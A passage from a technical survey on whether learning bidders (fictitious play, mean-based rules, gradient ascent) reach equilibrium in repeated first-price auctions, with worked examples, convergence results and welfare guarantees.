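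The lemma describes where play can settle, but it doesn't show that mean-based bidders converge. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that their first-price result holds without assuming convergence, at least for multiplicative weights.

Kolumbus and Nisan's auction theorems also cover only two bidders, as does Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues' extension to reserve prices. The definition extends easily to more bidders. Kolumbus and Nisan don't prove that the argument about lowest bids does too, but it probably does, since a bidder's payoff depends on its rivals only through their highest bid and how many of them make it.

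With more than one item, the test may exclude very little. Kolumbus and Nisan consider a first-price auction for two advertising slots with click-through rates of 1 and 0.5. The higher bidder gets the better slot, and each bidder pays its own bid per click. Both bidders value a click at 1, so total welfare is 1.5. In the only Nash equilibrium, each bidder independently bids at most x with probability x/(1 − x), for x up to 0.5, and revenue is 0.5.

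In simulations, the bids of two multiplicative-weights learners rose together, almost equal in every round, until they reached about one half, then dropped to near 0 and started rising again. Over the long run, each learner's bids had the same distribution as in the Nash equilibrium, but revenue was only about 0.46 because the two bids matched. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that such matched bidding is a coarse equilibrium, though they can't explain why the learners produced this particular distribution. Matched bids distributed uniformly between 0 and one half are also a coarse equilibrium, with revenue of 0.375.

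On a fine grid, the dominance test can't distinguish between these outcomes, because it depends only on which bids the bidders use, and the range of bids is the same in each case. A shared bid of 0 is also no longer a mistake, because the lower bidder still gets a slot. Raising the bid by a cent helps when the rival also bids 0, but when the rival bids higher, the bidder pays more for the same slot.

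Side payments can also make low bids worthwhile in the single-item auction. Kolumbus and colleagues let one bidder's software pay the other's. If the bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5, the best payment of the kind they analyze is 0.25, which the high-value bidder makes whenever its rival bids 0. The rival then earns 0.25 by bidding 0, even if it loses, so a slightly higher bid no longer dominates a bid of 0. Under their formulas, the payment makes both bidders better off and reduces revenue from about 0.5 to about 0.1.

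## Whether bidders who follow past averages reach equilibrium

Kolumbus and Nisan showed where the play of two mean-based bidders must end if it converges. Whether it converges depends mainly on how many bidders share the highest value and on whether values stay the same from round to round.

### Fictitious play

The oldest learning rule of this kind is fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1951. Each player assumes that its rivals will choose actions with the same frequencies as in the past, and plays a best reply to those frequencies.

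Hon-Snir, Monderer and Sela (1996), in *A Learning Approach to Auctions*, applied this to a repeated first-price auction with whole-number bids. Each bidder has a fixed value that the others don't know. Bidders may use fictitious play, a version that gives recent rounds more weight, or a rule that considers only the last few rounds (bounded recall). They prove that after some round the bids never change again and form a Nash equilibrium of the one-off auction with known values. If the values are 9 and 5, for example, the bids settle at 5 and 4.

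The theorem requires that bidders always bid below their value, though Hon-Snir and colleagues conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. It also requires that a bidder keep its last bid whenever that bid is still a best reply.

The second condition matters because a losing bidder is often indifferent. Once the bidder with value 9 always bids 5, the other bidder earns nothing with any bid below 5, so it might repeat the bids 4, 4, 1. The first bidder still prefers 5, which earns 4 per round, compared with an average of 3.33 from bidding 4 and 2.33 from bidding 2. The bids never settle, but their frequencies form a mixed equilibrium. Hon-Snir and colleagues prove that when two bidders use fictitious play, the frequencies always approach equilibrium, even without the second condition.

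Bounded recall is less forgiving. In an example that Larry Samuelson suggested, both bidders remember only the last round, and their bids can repeat this cycle:

(5, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4), (5, 4).

The bids start to cycle when the bidder with value 5, facing a bid of 5, switches from 4 to 1 for no gain. The other bidder then cuts its bid to 2, and the two bid each other up again. Because of the three ties, the item goes to the bidder with the lower value 30% of the time, so average welfare is 87% of the maximum. The average price is 3.8 instead of 5.

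### Mean-based rules

Fictitious play is also called follow-the-leader, because the best reply to the frequencies of past bids is the bid with the highest average past payoff. It is deterministic and can't guarantee low regret against every sequence of rival bids. Mean-based rules allow some randomness. The earlier definition fixed the number of rounds in advance. For bidders who don't know how long the auction will run, a threshold γₜ that falls to zero over time replaces the constant γ. If a bid's average payoff over the first t rounds is more than γₜ below another's, the bidder uses it in the next round with probability at most γₜ. Follow-the-leader meets this definition with γₜ = 0. The ε-greedy rule picks a bid at random with a small probability εₜ that falls to zero, and otherwise follows the leader.

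The exponential form of multiplicative weights is also mean-based when its learning rate falls over time, as long as the current rate multiplies each bid's total past payoff. If each round's payoff were instead weighted by the rate used in that round, early rounds would count more than late ones and the rule would not be mean-based.

### Climbing from zero

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, study mean-based bidders with fixed whole-number values. Bids run from 0 to one less than the bidder's value, and ties go to a random top bidder. Bidders drop low bids one after another, as in the repeated removal of dominated bids, but they do so by seeing that those bids have done poorly, not by reasoning about rivals.

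Suppose two or three bidders share the highest value, 5. If nobody bids below k, a bid of k can win only by tying. The table compares bidding k, as the others do, with bidding k + 1.

| Others' bid k | Matching it, two bidders | Matching it, three bidders | Bidding k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

A bid of 1 does better than 0, so bidders stop bidding 0. After that, 2 does better than 1, and 3 does better than 2. If rivals have been bidding too high for either k or k + 1 to win, the bidder still abandons k, because a bid of 4 always at least ties and so earns something, while k earns nothing.

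When all bidders bid 3, or v − 2 in general, whether they have a reason to raise their bids depends on how many of them there are. With two bidders, each has a half chance of a profit of 2, which is worth 1. Bidding v − 1 would give a certain profit of 1, so neither has a reason to change. With three bidders, a one-third chance of a profit of 2 is worth only 2/3, so each prefers to bid v − 1.

We can calculate the climb exactly for follow-the-leader bidders who all start at 0 and keep their last bid when it ties for the best average. Two bidders with value 5 bid 0 once, 1 twice, 2 seven times and 3 from then on. Three such bidders bid 0 once, 1 once, 2 three times, 3 sixteen times and 4 from then on. The later steps take longer because bidding higher would have meant overpaying in all the earlier rounds, and later gains must offset that before the higher bid has the best average.

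### One, two or three bidders with the highest value

Deng and colleagues consider two kinds of convergence. Time-average convergence means that the share of rounds in which the bids form a Nash equilibrium approaches 1. Last-iterate convergence means that the probabilities with which bidders choose their bids in each round approach an equilibrium. The results below assume that every bidder uses a mean-based rule, where v is the highest value and "yes" means convergence with probability 1.

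| Bidders with value v | Time-average convergence | Last-iterate convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Yes, to v − 1 | Yes |
| Two | Yes, to v − 1 or v − 2 | Yes at v − 1, not always at v − 2 |
| One | Not always | Not always |

(*Mean-based algorithms* describes the condition for time-average convergence as at least two bidders using mean-based rules. In the theorem all bidders use them, and the condition is that at least two share the highest value.)

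With two top bidders, the outcome depends on how much the low bids of the early rounds still count. For either bidder, the average advantage of v − 2 over v − 1 is

(share of rounds in which the highest rival bid was below v − 2) − ½ × (share in which it was v − 1).

In simulations with two bidders who valued the item at 4, ε-greedy ended at v − 2 in 868 of 1,000 runs and at v − 1 in the other 132. The formula may explain why v − 2 was more common. When a rival picks one of its four possible bids at random, half of its bids are below 2 and a quarter are 3, so experimenting favours v − 2 on balance.

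Multiplicative weights ended at v − 1 in all 1,000 runs, probably because its learning rate falls over time, so a small fixed lead for v − 2 matters less and less. Each bidder then bids v − 1 almost as often as v − 2, and each bid of v − 1 improves the record of v − 1 for the other bidder.

If a third bidder has value v − 1, only the equilibrium at v − 1 is possible. If the top two bid v − 2, the third bidder would match them, and in a three-way tie each of the top two would prefer to bid more.

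The failure of last-iterate convergence with two top bidders is rather artificial. Deng and colleagues construct a rule that occasionally bids v − 1 with certainty when v − 2 leads by less than the definition's threshold, which the definition allows. If this happens infinitely many times but less and less often, bids never settle, although almost every round is in equilibrium.

With a single top bidder, the difficulty is again that losers are indifferent. Suppose that the values are 10, 7 and 7 and that all three bidders follow the leader. They can repeat this cycle:

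(7, 6, 1), (7, 1, 6), (7, 1, 1).

The third set of bids is not an equilibrium, because the top bidder could have won with a bid of 2. The top bidder keeps bidding 7 because it earns 3 every round, while a bid of 2 wins only one round in three and earns 2.67 on average. So a third of all rounds are out of equilibrium forever. Even so, the bidder with the highest value wins every round at a price of 7, as in equilibrium.

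In simulations with values of 8 and 6, the failure to converge did affect who won. Under ε-greedy, the bidder with value 8 mostly bid 6 but sometimes experimented with lower bids. Its rival could profit from those experiments by bidding 3. The bidder with value 8 then found that 5 was enough to win, the rival moved up to 5 and tied, and the bidder with value 8 returned to 6. Under multiplicative weights, the bidder with value 8 seemed to settle at 6, and only its rival's bids kept changing. Deng and colleagues prove non-convergence only for follow-the-leader, and leave open what happens with mean-based rules that also guarantee low regret.

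A more general theorem helps to explain the pattern. *Mean-based algorithms* reports that Durmann and colleagues proved in 2026 that, in any finite game, the current play of mean-based learners converges to the actions that survive repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. In this auction, only v − 1 survives when there are three or more top bidders, and v − 2 also survives when there are two. With values of 8 and 6, every bid from 1 to 6 survives for the stronger bidder and every bid from 0 to 5 for the weaker one, so the theorem does little to predict where their bids will end up.

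### Dealing with random bids

The climb is easy to follow when bidders always drop a bid with a poor record. But mean-based bidders may still use such a bid with probability up to γₜ, and a run of unlucky draws could bring it back into use. Deng and colleagues deal with this by dividing time into longer and longer periods, a technique adapted from *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020).

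1. Start the first period late enough for γₜ to be small. From then on, each top bidder bids 0 with probability at most γₜ, whatever has happened before.
2. By the end of the period, bids of 0 are almost certainly rare in the whole record. (Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random steps can stray from its expected value, gives the probability.)
3. As long as bids of 0 are rare, 1 has a clearly worse average than some higher bid, so in the next period bidders use 1 with probability at most γₜ too.
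4. Make the next period long enough to outweigh all the earlier rounds in which bids of 1 were common. Those bids are then rare in the record as well, and the argument moves on to 2.

The probability of failure at any step shrinks as the first period starts later, which is why convergence happens with probability 1.

### How long elimination takes

In this proof, each new period multiplies the total time by at least 8NV, where N is the number of bidders and V is an upper limit on values. For three bidders with value 5, the periods needed to eliminate bids of 0, 1 and 2 add up to more than 80 trillion rounds. The bound grows exponentially with the value, but it is surely far too pessimistic. In the simulations with two bidders of value 4, every run settled within 2,000 rounds. Deng and colleagues do not establish the true rate of convergence.

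Follow-the-leader is much faster than the bound suggests. Take two bidders who value an item at $1, bid in whole cents and start at 0. At a bid of b cents, the climb pauses until the total number of rounds has grown by a factor of about

1 + 2/(98 − b).

This factor is close to 1 for low bids, because one more cent is little compared with the value of the extra wins. It reaches 3 at 97 cents. The bidders get to 98 cents after about 100,000 rounds, and they spend two thirds of that time at 97.

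Elimination can take far longer in other games. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) constructs a two-player game called "diamond in the rough". Each player picks a number from 1 to K and earns an amount proportional to it. Player A incurs a penalty for going more than one above player B's number, and B incurs one for going above A's number at all. For A, 2 is always better than 1. Once A has dropped 1, 2 is always better than 1 for B too, and so on. After 2K − 2 eliminations only the pair (K, K) is left, which is also the best outcome for both players.

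Wu and colleagues prove that a family of standard rules, including exponential weights and fictitious play, needs exponentially many rounds to reach equilibrium if the penalty is at least 3K² and learning rates don't increase. With probability at least one quarter, one of the players still isn't using its equilibrium action after 3^(K−2) rounds, which is about 390 million for K = 20. This happens even if players see what every action would have earned. Each action looks good until the other player moves on, and by then the action has built up a large lead. Overcoming that lead takes a number of rounds proportional to the number already played, so every step multiplies the total by at least some constant greater than 1. In the auction with bids in cents, the factor is close to 1 for most steps.

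Algorithms that drive swap regret toward zero can still leave players far from the only correlated equilibrium, because a tiny gain from deviating at each step is enough to keep them away from it. With K = 10 and a penalty of 10, Wu and colleagues calculate that one of the fastest known algorithms brings average swap regret below one billionth after 10¹³ rounds. Even with regret that low, players might never choose (10, 10), and welfare can be half of the maximum.

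Wu and colleagues remedy this by modifying exponential weights to give less weight to older payoffs. In each round t, the modified algorithm multiplies all past scores by (t/(t + 1))^β before adding the new payoff. If every player uses it with a suitable β, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) gives a faster algorithm for the same task.

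Bidders who see only their own results have to keep trying bids that look bad to learn how bad they are. *Mean-based algorithms* proves that for these bidders γₜ, the threshold for recognizing a bad bid, can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/√t. After a million rounds, it would still be on the order of a thousandth of the payoff range.

### Values that change every round

Feng and colleagues let each bidder draw a new value every round from the grid 1/H, 2/H, …, 1, rather than keeping it fixed as in the setting so far. Each bidder keeps a separate record of average payoffs for each possible value. All bidders begin with a long exploration phase in which they bid uniformly at random, whatever their values.

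In a second-price auction, mean-based bidders then bid truthfully with high probability in every later round. Truthful bids gain a lead during exploration and never lose it, because no other bid ever does better. The lead also keeps growing, because Feng and colleagues assume that the highest rival value can be anywhere on the grid. Every untruthful bid therefore sometimes earns less than the truthful one, even after the rivals have become truthful. With fixed values, untruthful bids can stop earning less, which is why the losing bidder in the previous section stopped learning.

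With two bidders and ten equally likely values, the theorem requires about 7.7 million random rounds to keep the risk of exploration misleading the bidders below 1%. Simulated bidders converged much sooner.

For first-price auctions, Feng and colleagues cover two bidders with uniform values. After exploring, each bids half of its value, rounded up to the grid, with high probability. The bound on the probability of failure contains a term that grows with the logarithm of time, so a longer run needs more exploration. The uniform distribution helps. Against a rival who bids at random, a bid of b wins with probability of about b, so the best bid for a bidder with value v is v/2. That is also the best reply to a rival who already plays the equilibrium, so the equilibrium bid already does best during exploration. If each value lay below v with probability v², the equilibrium bid would be 2v/3,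 but v/2 would still do best during exploration.

Hon-Snir and colleagues report that Hon-Snir's thesis proved that fictitious play reaches equilibrium when values are redrawn uniformly from at most seven whole numbers. Simulations suggested that it also does so with more than seven.

*On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) uses a small first-price auction to show that the outcome can differ for other distributions. Two bidders each have value 1 with probability 1/3 and value 0 otherwise, and the possible bids are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A bidder with value 0 bids 0. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13.

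Heymann analyzes a continuous version of fictitious play in which both bidders have the same record. When ties are split evenly, the best reply moves from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 and back to 0.1. Let s be 60 times the amount by which 0.2 outperforms 0.3 at the moment when the best reply switches from 0.1 to 0.2. One cycle later it is

12s/(9s + 2).

In equilibrium s is 0, but a small deviation grows about sixfold per cycle. Starting from 0.01, s becomes 0.06, 0.27, 0.74 and 1.02, and approaches 10/9. Larger values fall towards 10/9 too. The bidders therefore end up in a permanent cycle, even if they start very close to equilibrium. But by Heymann's formulas, the payoffs of the three bids never differ by more than about 0.03 on this cycle, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 0.65.

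Changing the tie-breaking rule so that tied bidders both get nothing removes the cycle. Heymann proves that under this rule, if nobody bids their value or more, fictitious play always converges to an equilibrium of the modified auction for two symmetric bidders with any finite set of independent values. Bidders with the lowest value settle first, at the highest bid below that value, then those with the next value, and so on upwards.

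Sellers are unlikely to adopt such a rule, but Heymann proposes it as a way to compute equilibria. The result is an approximate equilibrium of the original auction. No bidder could gain more by deviating than half the highest value times the probability of the most common bid. This bound is small when bids are spread over a fine grid. In the small example, with the low value raised slightly above 0 to satisfy the theorem's conditions, the new probabilities are 25%, 32% and 43%. A bidder with value 1 who deviated from them under the usual tie-breaking rule would gain only about 0.005.

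## Whether gradient learning reaches equilibrium

In auction simulations, bidders often learn by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves a bidder's strategy a small step in the direction that currently raises its payoff. Bids in these simulations tend to settle near the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, even in auctions that are hard to solve by hand. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, call this accuracy remarkable and the theory behind it incomplete.

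Theory gives several reasons to doubt that gradient learning reaches equilibrium in first-price auctions. The usual convergence proofs require a game to be monotone, or at least to meet the weaker Minty condition, which roughly requires that the players' gradients never point away from the equilibrium. First-price auctions meet neither requirement. The results on mean-based bidders don't apply either, because gradient ascent is not mean-based. It may even keep using strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

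### The update

In online gradient ascent, a bidder has a probability x(b) for each allowed bid b. After each round, it calculates the payoff u(b) that each bid would earn on average against its rivals' current probabilities. It then moves to

new x = the probability distribution nearest to x + ηu,

where η is the step size. As long as no probability would fall below zero, this adds to each bid's probability η times the difference between its payoff and the plain average over all bids.

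In an example from *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, two bidders have values 5 and 3. The weaker bidder currently bids 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the stronger bidder updates as follows.

| Bid | Probability | Expected payoff | Payoff minus average | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.15 | 0.215 |
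| 2 | 0.1 | 2.85 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1 | −1.25 | 0.025 |

Strictly dominated strategies can survive under the rule because further losses have no effect once a strategy's probability reaches zero. Suppose a player's three actions A, B and C earn 3, 2 and 0 in odd rounds and 0, −1 and 4 in even rounds. B always earns 1 less than A. If the player starts by always choosing C and uses a step size of 0.2, the first update gives probabilities of about 0.27, 0.07 and 0.67. The second returns the player to always choosing C, and the cycle repeats, so B has about a 7% chance of being chosen in every other round. Exponential weights would eventually drop B because it sets probabilities from total payoffs.

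Shrinking the steps over time doesn't necessarily help, since the cycle can slow down as the steps shrink. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* reports that gradient ascent may fail to eliminate strictly dominated strategies, even on average over time. Other learning processes have the same weakness. *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) proves that every deterministic evolutionary process meeting four mild requirements fails to eliminate such strategies in some games.

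### Regret against more than fixed bids

With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, gradient ascent has vanishing regret, so average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This convergence alone would allow revenue as low as 26% of the item's value. Gradient ascent doesn't generally eliminate swap regret, but it has low regret against many deviations besides fixed bids.

To see why, take any smooth function h of a bidder's probabilities, and let ∇h be the direction in which h rises fastest. Suppose the bidder wonders what it would have gained by shifting its probabilities slightly in the direction ∇h in every round. Its gain per unit of shift is ∇h · u. But gradient ascent itself moves the probabilities by ηu, which raises h by about η(∇h · u). The gain that the bidder missed is therefore proportional to the rise in h. Since h is bounded, it can't keep rising, and the average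 missed gain must vanish:

(1/T) × Σₜ ∇h(xₜ) · uₜ ≤ C × (1/η_T + Σₜ ηₜ)/T,

where ηₜ is the step size in round t and C is a constant. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The argument requires that ∇h never try to push a probability below zero. Ordinary regret is the special case in which h measures closeness to a fixed bid.

Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, work out what this implies when h is quadratic. They define a semicoarse correlated equilibrium as a joint distribution of bids in which no bidder gains from any of the resulting deviations. Such a deviation moves probability from a bid b to another bid b′ at the rate Q(b′, b) + q(b′), and it has to meet three conditions:

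1. It only moves probability between bids, without creating or destroying any.
2. When it replaces a bid, it takes probability from that bid alone.
3. Q is symmetric. Apart from the term q, which depends only on the destination, as much flows from b to b′ as from b′ to b.

The third condition holds because h increases along ∇h, so a path that follows ∇h cannot return to its starting point. The condition excludes some deviations that must be unprofitable in a correlated equilibrium. For example, if there are at least three possible bids, replacing a bid of 5 with 3 and leaving all other bids unchanged violates the condition.

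Ahunbay and Bichler prove that all the permitted deviations are combinations of two kinds:

- Choose a group of bids. Whenever your bid is in the group, replace it with one drawn evenly from all the bids outside the group.
- Arrange some bids in a circle, and replace each with one of its two neighbours at random.

If the group contains every bid except one, the first kind amounts to switching to a fixed bid. Every semicoarse equilibrium is therefore a coarse one. Both kinds are also random mixtures of ordinary replacement rules, so every correlated equilibrium is semicoarse:

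correlated ⊆ semicoarse ⊆ coarse correlated.

When all bidders use gradient ascent with suitable step sizes, their average play approaches the semicoarse set, even if their step sizes differ.

### Three top bidders and two

Suppose several bidders share the highest value v, bid in whole numbers up to v − 1 and all tie at some low bid k. If one of them instead chose uniformly at random from the higher bids, k + 1 to v − 1, that bidder would always win and earn an average profit of (v − k)/2. This is more than the expected profit of (v − k)/3 from a three-way tie, but the same as the expected profit from a two-way tie.

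Ahunbay and Bichler prove that with at least three top bidders, every set of bids that occurs in a semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. For two top bidders with values of 1 and bids in multiples of 1/50, they computed the semicoarse equilibrium furthest from Nash and found that it was clearly far from Nash. The number of top bidders also mattered for mean-based learning, but two were enough for average play to converge.

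With two bidders, the result is close enough that the spacing of the allowed bids can change it. Suppose the allowed bids are the squares of 0, 1/50, 2/50 and so on up to 1, which puts them closer together at the low end. Against an opponent who bids 0, a bidder who picks uniformly at random from the bids above 0 then earns about 0.66 on average, compared with 0.5 from tying at 0. For this grid, the computed semicoarse equilibria have both bidders at one of the top two bids. Adding more low bids would not matter in this way for coarse or correlated equilibria, because it doesn't change the gain from any particular bid. But it does change the path of gradient ascent, which compares the payoff of each bid with the plain average over all bids.

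The problem doesn't arise when two firms compete on price and demand falls as prices rise. Suppose two firms with no costs both charge 0.5, and a fraction 1 − p of the market buys at price p. Each firm earns 0.125, but a firm that instead drew its price uniformly between 0 and 0.5 would earn about 0.167 on average. Ahunbay and Bichler show that when demand falls with price, two lowest-cost firms are enough to reach a Nash equilibrium. The first-price auction corresponds to the borderline case in which demand doesn't depend on price.

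### Removing bids with potential functions

*Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* solves the two-bidder case and drops the requirement that anyone share the highest value. Let the values be whole numbers v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ and so on, with ties broken at random and everyone bidding below their value. If bidders 1 and 2 use gradient ascent, then in the long run

average welfare ≥ v₁ − 2 and average revenue ≥ v₂ − 2.

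The other bidders may behave in any way, as long as they never bid their value or more. If v₁ is at least v₂ + 2, the share of rounds in which bidder 1 bids exactly v₂ approaches 1. For example, if bidder 1's value is $1 and bidder 2's is 50 cents, bidder 1 ends up paying 50 cents in almost every round, as it would in a second-price auction with truthful bids.

The proof removes bidder 1's lowest bid, then the next lowest, and so on until only bids of at least v₂ − 2 are left. To remove a bid ℓ, it needs a function h, called a potential, that rises under gradient ascent at least as fast as the probability that bidder 1 bids ℓ:

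rate at which h rises ≥ Pr[bidder 1 bids ℓ].

This must hold for any probabilities the bidders use. Because h is bounded, its average rate of increase can't stay positive, so the average probability of ℓ must go to zero.

The obvious measures of progress don't work as potentials. The average second-highest bid does not always rise, since a step of size 0.01 lowers it from 0.14 to 0.1393 in the example with values 5 and 3. The total that bidders could gain by changing their bids may increase after a step instead of falling.

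The potential in the proof instead combines two deviations. Bidder 1 moves from ℓ to an even draw from its higher bids, and bidder 2 moves from any bid of ℓ or less to a higher one. When bidder 1 bids ℓ, there are three possibilities:

- Someone bids more than ℓ. Bidder 1 is losing and would gain from its deviation.
- Everyone else bids less than ℓ. Bidder 1's deviation would cost it money, because it is already winning. But bidder 2 is losing and would gain by bidding higher. The proof gives bidder 2's deviation enough weight to outweigh bidder 1's loss.
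- The highest rival bid is exactly ℓ. If only bidders 1 and 2 tie, an even draw from the higher bids gains neither of them anything.

The bids disappear one after another, but they need not be dominated. When everyone else bids less than ℓ, bidder 1 does better with ℓ than with any higher bid, so no higher bid dominates ℓ. The potential argument only requires the two bidders' weighted gains to have a positive sum. It also removes none of bidder 2's bids, so a losing bidder can keep making very low bids.

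### Why the potentials are cubic

The tie at ℓ is the case that quadratic potentials can't handle. Ahunbay and Bichler had shown that in games where at least two players have more than two actions, gradient ascent guarantees low regret against no linear deviations beyond the semicoarse ones. A deviation is linear if the way it replaces a bid doesn't depend on how often the bidder uses its various bids. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* therefore turns to non-linear deviations, which come from cubic potentials of the form

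g(x) = h(x) × (1 − c · x).

Here h is one of the quadratic potentials, and c is a list of small numbers that favours some replacement bids over others. In the proof, c is 1/2 for the bid ℓ + 1 and slightly negative for every higher bid, so bidder 2's deviation favours ℓ + 1, the lowest bid that would break the tie.

Suppose both values are 5 and both bidders always bid 0, earning 2.5 each. If one bidder instead picks 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability while the other stays at 0, that bidder still earns 2.5 on average. The cubic potential puts a 56% probability on bidding 1 and splits the rest equally among 2, 3 and 4, which raises the average to 3.125.

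The deviation can't always favour the low bid this strongly, because it would then require taking probability from bids that the bidder isn't using. If bidder 2 bids 0 only 10% of the time and otherwise spreads its bids evenly, the chance of replacing 0 with 1 is only 28%, and the gain per replacement falls from 0.625 to about 0.06. But a tie at 0 is then unlikely. Bidder 2 usually bids more than bidder 1, and the gain comes from bidder 1's own deviation.

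Bids removed in earlier rounds become rare but never quite disappear, and a later potential might fall when a bidder uses one. To combine the rounds of removal, the proof adds all the potentials together and gives the earlier ones much larger weights, so that the total still rises. These weights grow exponentially with v₂, and so does the resulting bound on convergence time. For values of about 100 (an item worth $1, with bids in cents), the bound is therefore too large to be useful for a realistic number of rounds. The paper suggests that better weights might make the bound polynomial.

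The two units of slack are partly unavoidable. If the top two bidders have equal values well above everyone else's, v₁ − 1 and v₁ − 2 are both equilibrium bids, so neither can be ruled out. If v₁ = v₂ + 1, the average probability of the bid v₂ − 2 does go to zero, but with the usual step sizes the proven bound on it shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

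### Private values

Gradient learners with private values keep a separate set of bid probabilities for each possible value. Ahunbay and Bichler's 2024 uniqueness results explain why these learners reach equilibrium in all-pay auctions, but for first-price auctions the results require a strictly concave distribution function, which makes low values more likely than high ones. Computations suggest that the first-price result extends to uniform values as the bid grid becomes finer, but not to distributions that make high values more likely.

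Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) ask in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* whether semicoarse equilibria do better. In their Bayesian version, a bidder may use a different deviation for each value, and each deviation must meet the three conditions above. A bidder's bid must also reveal nothing about rivals' values beyond what the bidder's own value reveals. They prove that if all bidders use gradient ascent with suitable step sizes, average play can settle only on equilibria of this kind.

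A linear program measures how much these equilibria can vary by finding the one furthest from the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The number of possible deviations grows faster than exponentially with the number of bids, but an equivalent program of polynomial size exists. The computations cover two bidders whose values and bids are multiples of 1/ξ between 0 and 1.

Under one of the distributions, a value is below v with probability v², so the equilibrium bid is 2v/3. Coarse equilibria can stay far from this bid even on fine grids, but semicoarse equilibria move closer to it as the grid gets finer. In the worst case, their average squared distance from the equilibrium bid falls roughly as 1/(10ξ). The typical distance is therefore about 0.07 at ξ = 20, and halving it would take a grid four times as fine (ξ = 80).

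The set shrinks more slowly when the distribution favours high values more strongly, or when values cluster around one half. Both cases resemble an auction between two bidders who are known to have equal values, where the semicoarse conditions are too weak. Cubic potentials handle that auction, but nobody has yet extended them to private values.

Outside the concave case, the only evidence that the set shrinks to a single equilibrium is numerical and comes from coarse grids. With ξ = 30, the program has about 180,000 variables and takes 11 minutes to solve, and Bürgermeister and colleagues did not go further because the calculations were becoming unstable. Their theorem on average play also assumes that bidders know their exact expected payoffs, whereas real bidders see only the outcomes of particular auctions.

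### Convergence of the current strategy

Average play can be close to equilibrium even if bids keep cycling. Bichler and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence, meaning that the bids themselves converge, for first-price auctions with private values, but they study a different kind of gradient learning. Each bidder has a single bid α(v) for each value v and adjusts that bid directly, rather than adjusting probabilities over possible bids. All bidders share one strategy and update it in the same way.

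With two bidders and uniform values, the bid at value v changes at the rate

−v + (v − α(v))/α′(v).

The first term is the cost of bidding more, because the bidder wins with probability v and would pay the extra amount whenever it wins. The second term is the benefit of beating more rivals. It is large when the slope α′(v) is small, because rivals' bids are then close together and a small increase overtakes many of them.

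The following example shows how the Minty condition fails. Suppose everyone bids 0.8v for values up to 0.5 and 0.3 + 0.2v for higher values. These bids are above the equilibrium bid v/2 for every value between 0 and 1. A bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.46, above the equilibrium bid of 0.40, but would gain by bidding even more because high-value rivals' bids are so close together. Averaged over all values, the squared distance from equilibrium grows.

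Bichler and colleagues therefore follow the largest error instead. Let y be the difference between α(v) and v/2 at the value where it is greatest. If the strategy is smooth there, α must have the same slope as the equilibrium strategy, 1/2. The bid therefore changes at the rate

−v + (v/2 − y)/(1/2) = −2y,

so the largest error shrinks even while errors at other values grow. Much of the proof extends this argument to strategies with kinks or flat stretches. If both bidders start by bidding 0 at every value, for example, they immediately begin to bid a growing fraction of their values, and after time t no bid is more than ½e^(−4t) from equilibrium.

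The theorem covers any number of bidders whose values are independent draws from the same distribution, provided its density is continuous and always positive. It also covers first-price auctions for advertising slots and pay-as-bid auctions for several units when each bidder wants only one. Bichler and colleagues call this class "Möbius pricing games" because the rate of change depends on the slope through a ratio of two linear expressions, known as a Möbius transformation. The class excludes all-pay auctions and auctions with risk-averse bidders.

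With two bidders, the error shrinks exponentially. With n ≥ 3, the error is guaranteed to be at most of order t^(−1/(n − 2)). For ten bidders, halving the error could eventually require learning for 256 times as long. Convergence is slow because bidders with low values hardly ever win, so changing their bids makes almost no difference to their expected payoff.

The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes all bidders share one strategy. Some of the simulations that prompted this research also gave all bidders a common strategy, so the theorem helps to explain their success. It doesn't apply to rival firms that start from different bids, learn at different speeds or see different random outcomes, and Bichler and colleagues leave open whether their result holds when bidders learn independently. A shared strategy also doesn't guarantee convergence under every learning rule, since the two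 bidders in Heymann's fictitious-play example had identical records and still cycled.

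## Welfare guarantees when bidding never settles

Convergence matters mainly because equilibria tend to be efficient. If welfare is high all along, it may not matter whether bids ever settle. A welfare guarantee can apply at three different times:

- **At the limit:** welfare is high once bids settle, which may take very long or never happen.
- **On average:** total welfare over many rounds is high, although some rounds may go badly.
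- **At every round after some point:** welfare becomes high and stays high.

A guarantee for every round implies one for the long-run average, but the reverse does not hold. An average of 50% could mean that every second round fails completely. An advertiser buying a million impressions can probably accept that, but a seller who might stop the process at any moment and hand over the items cannot.

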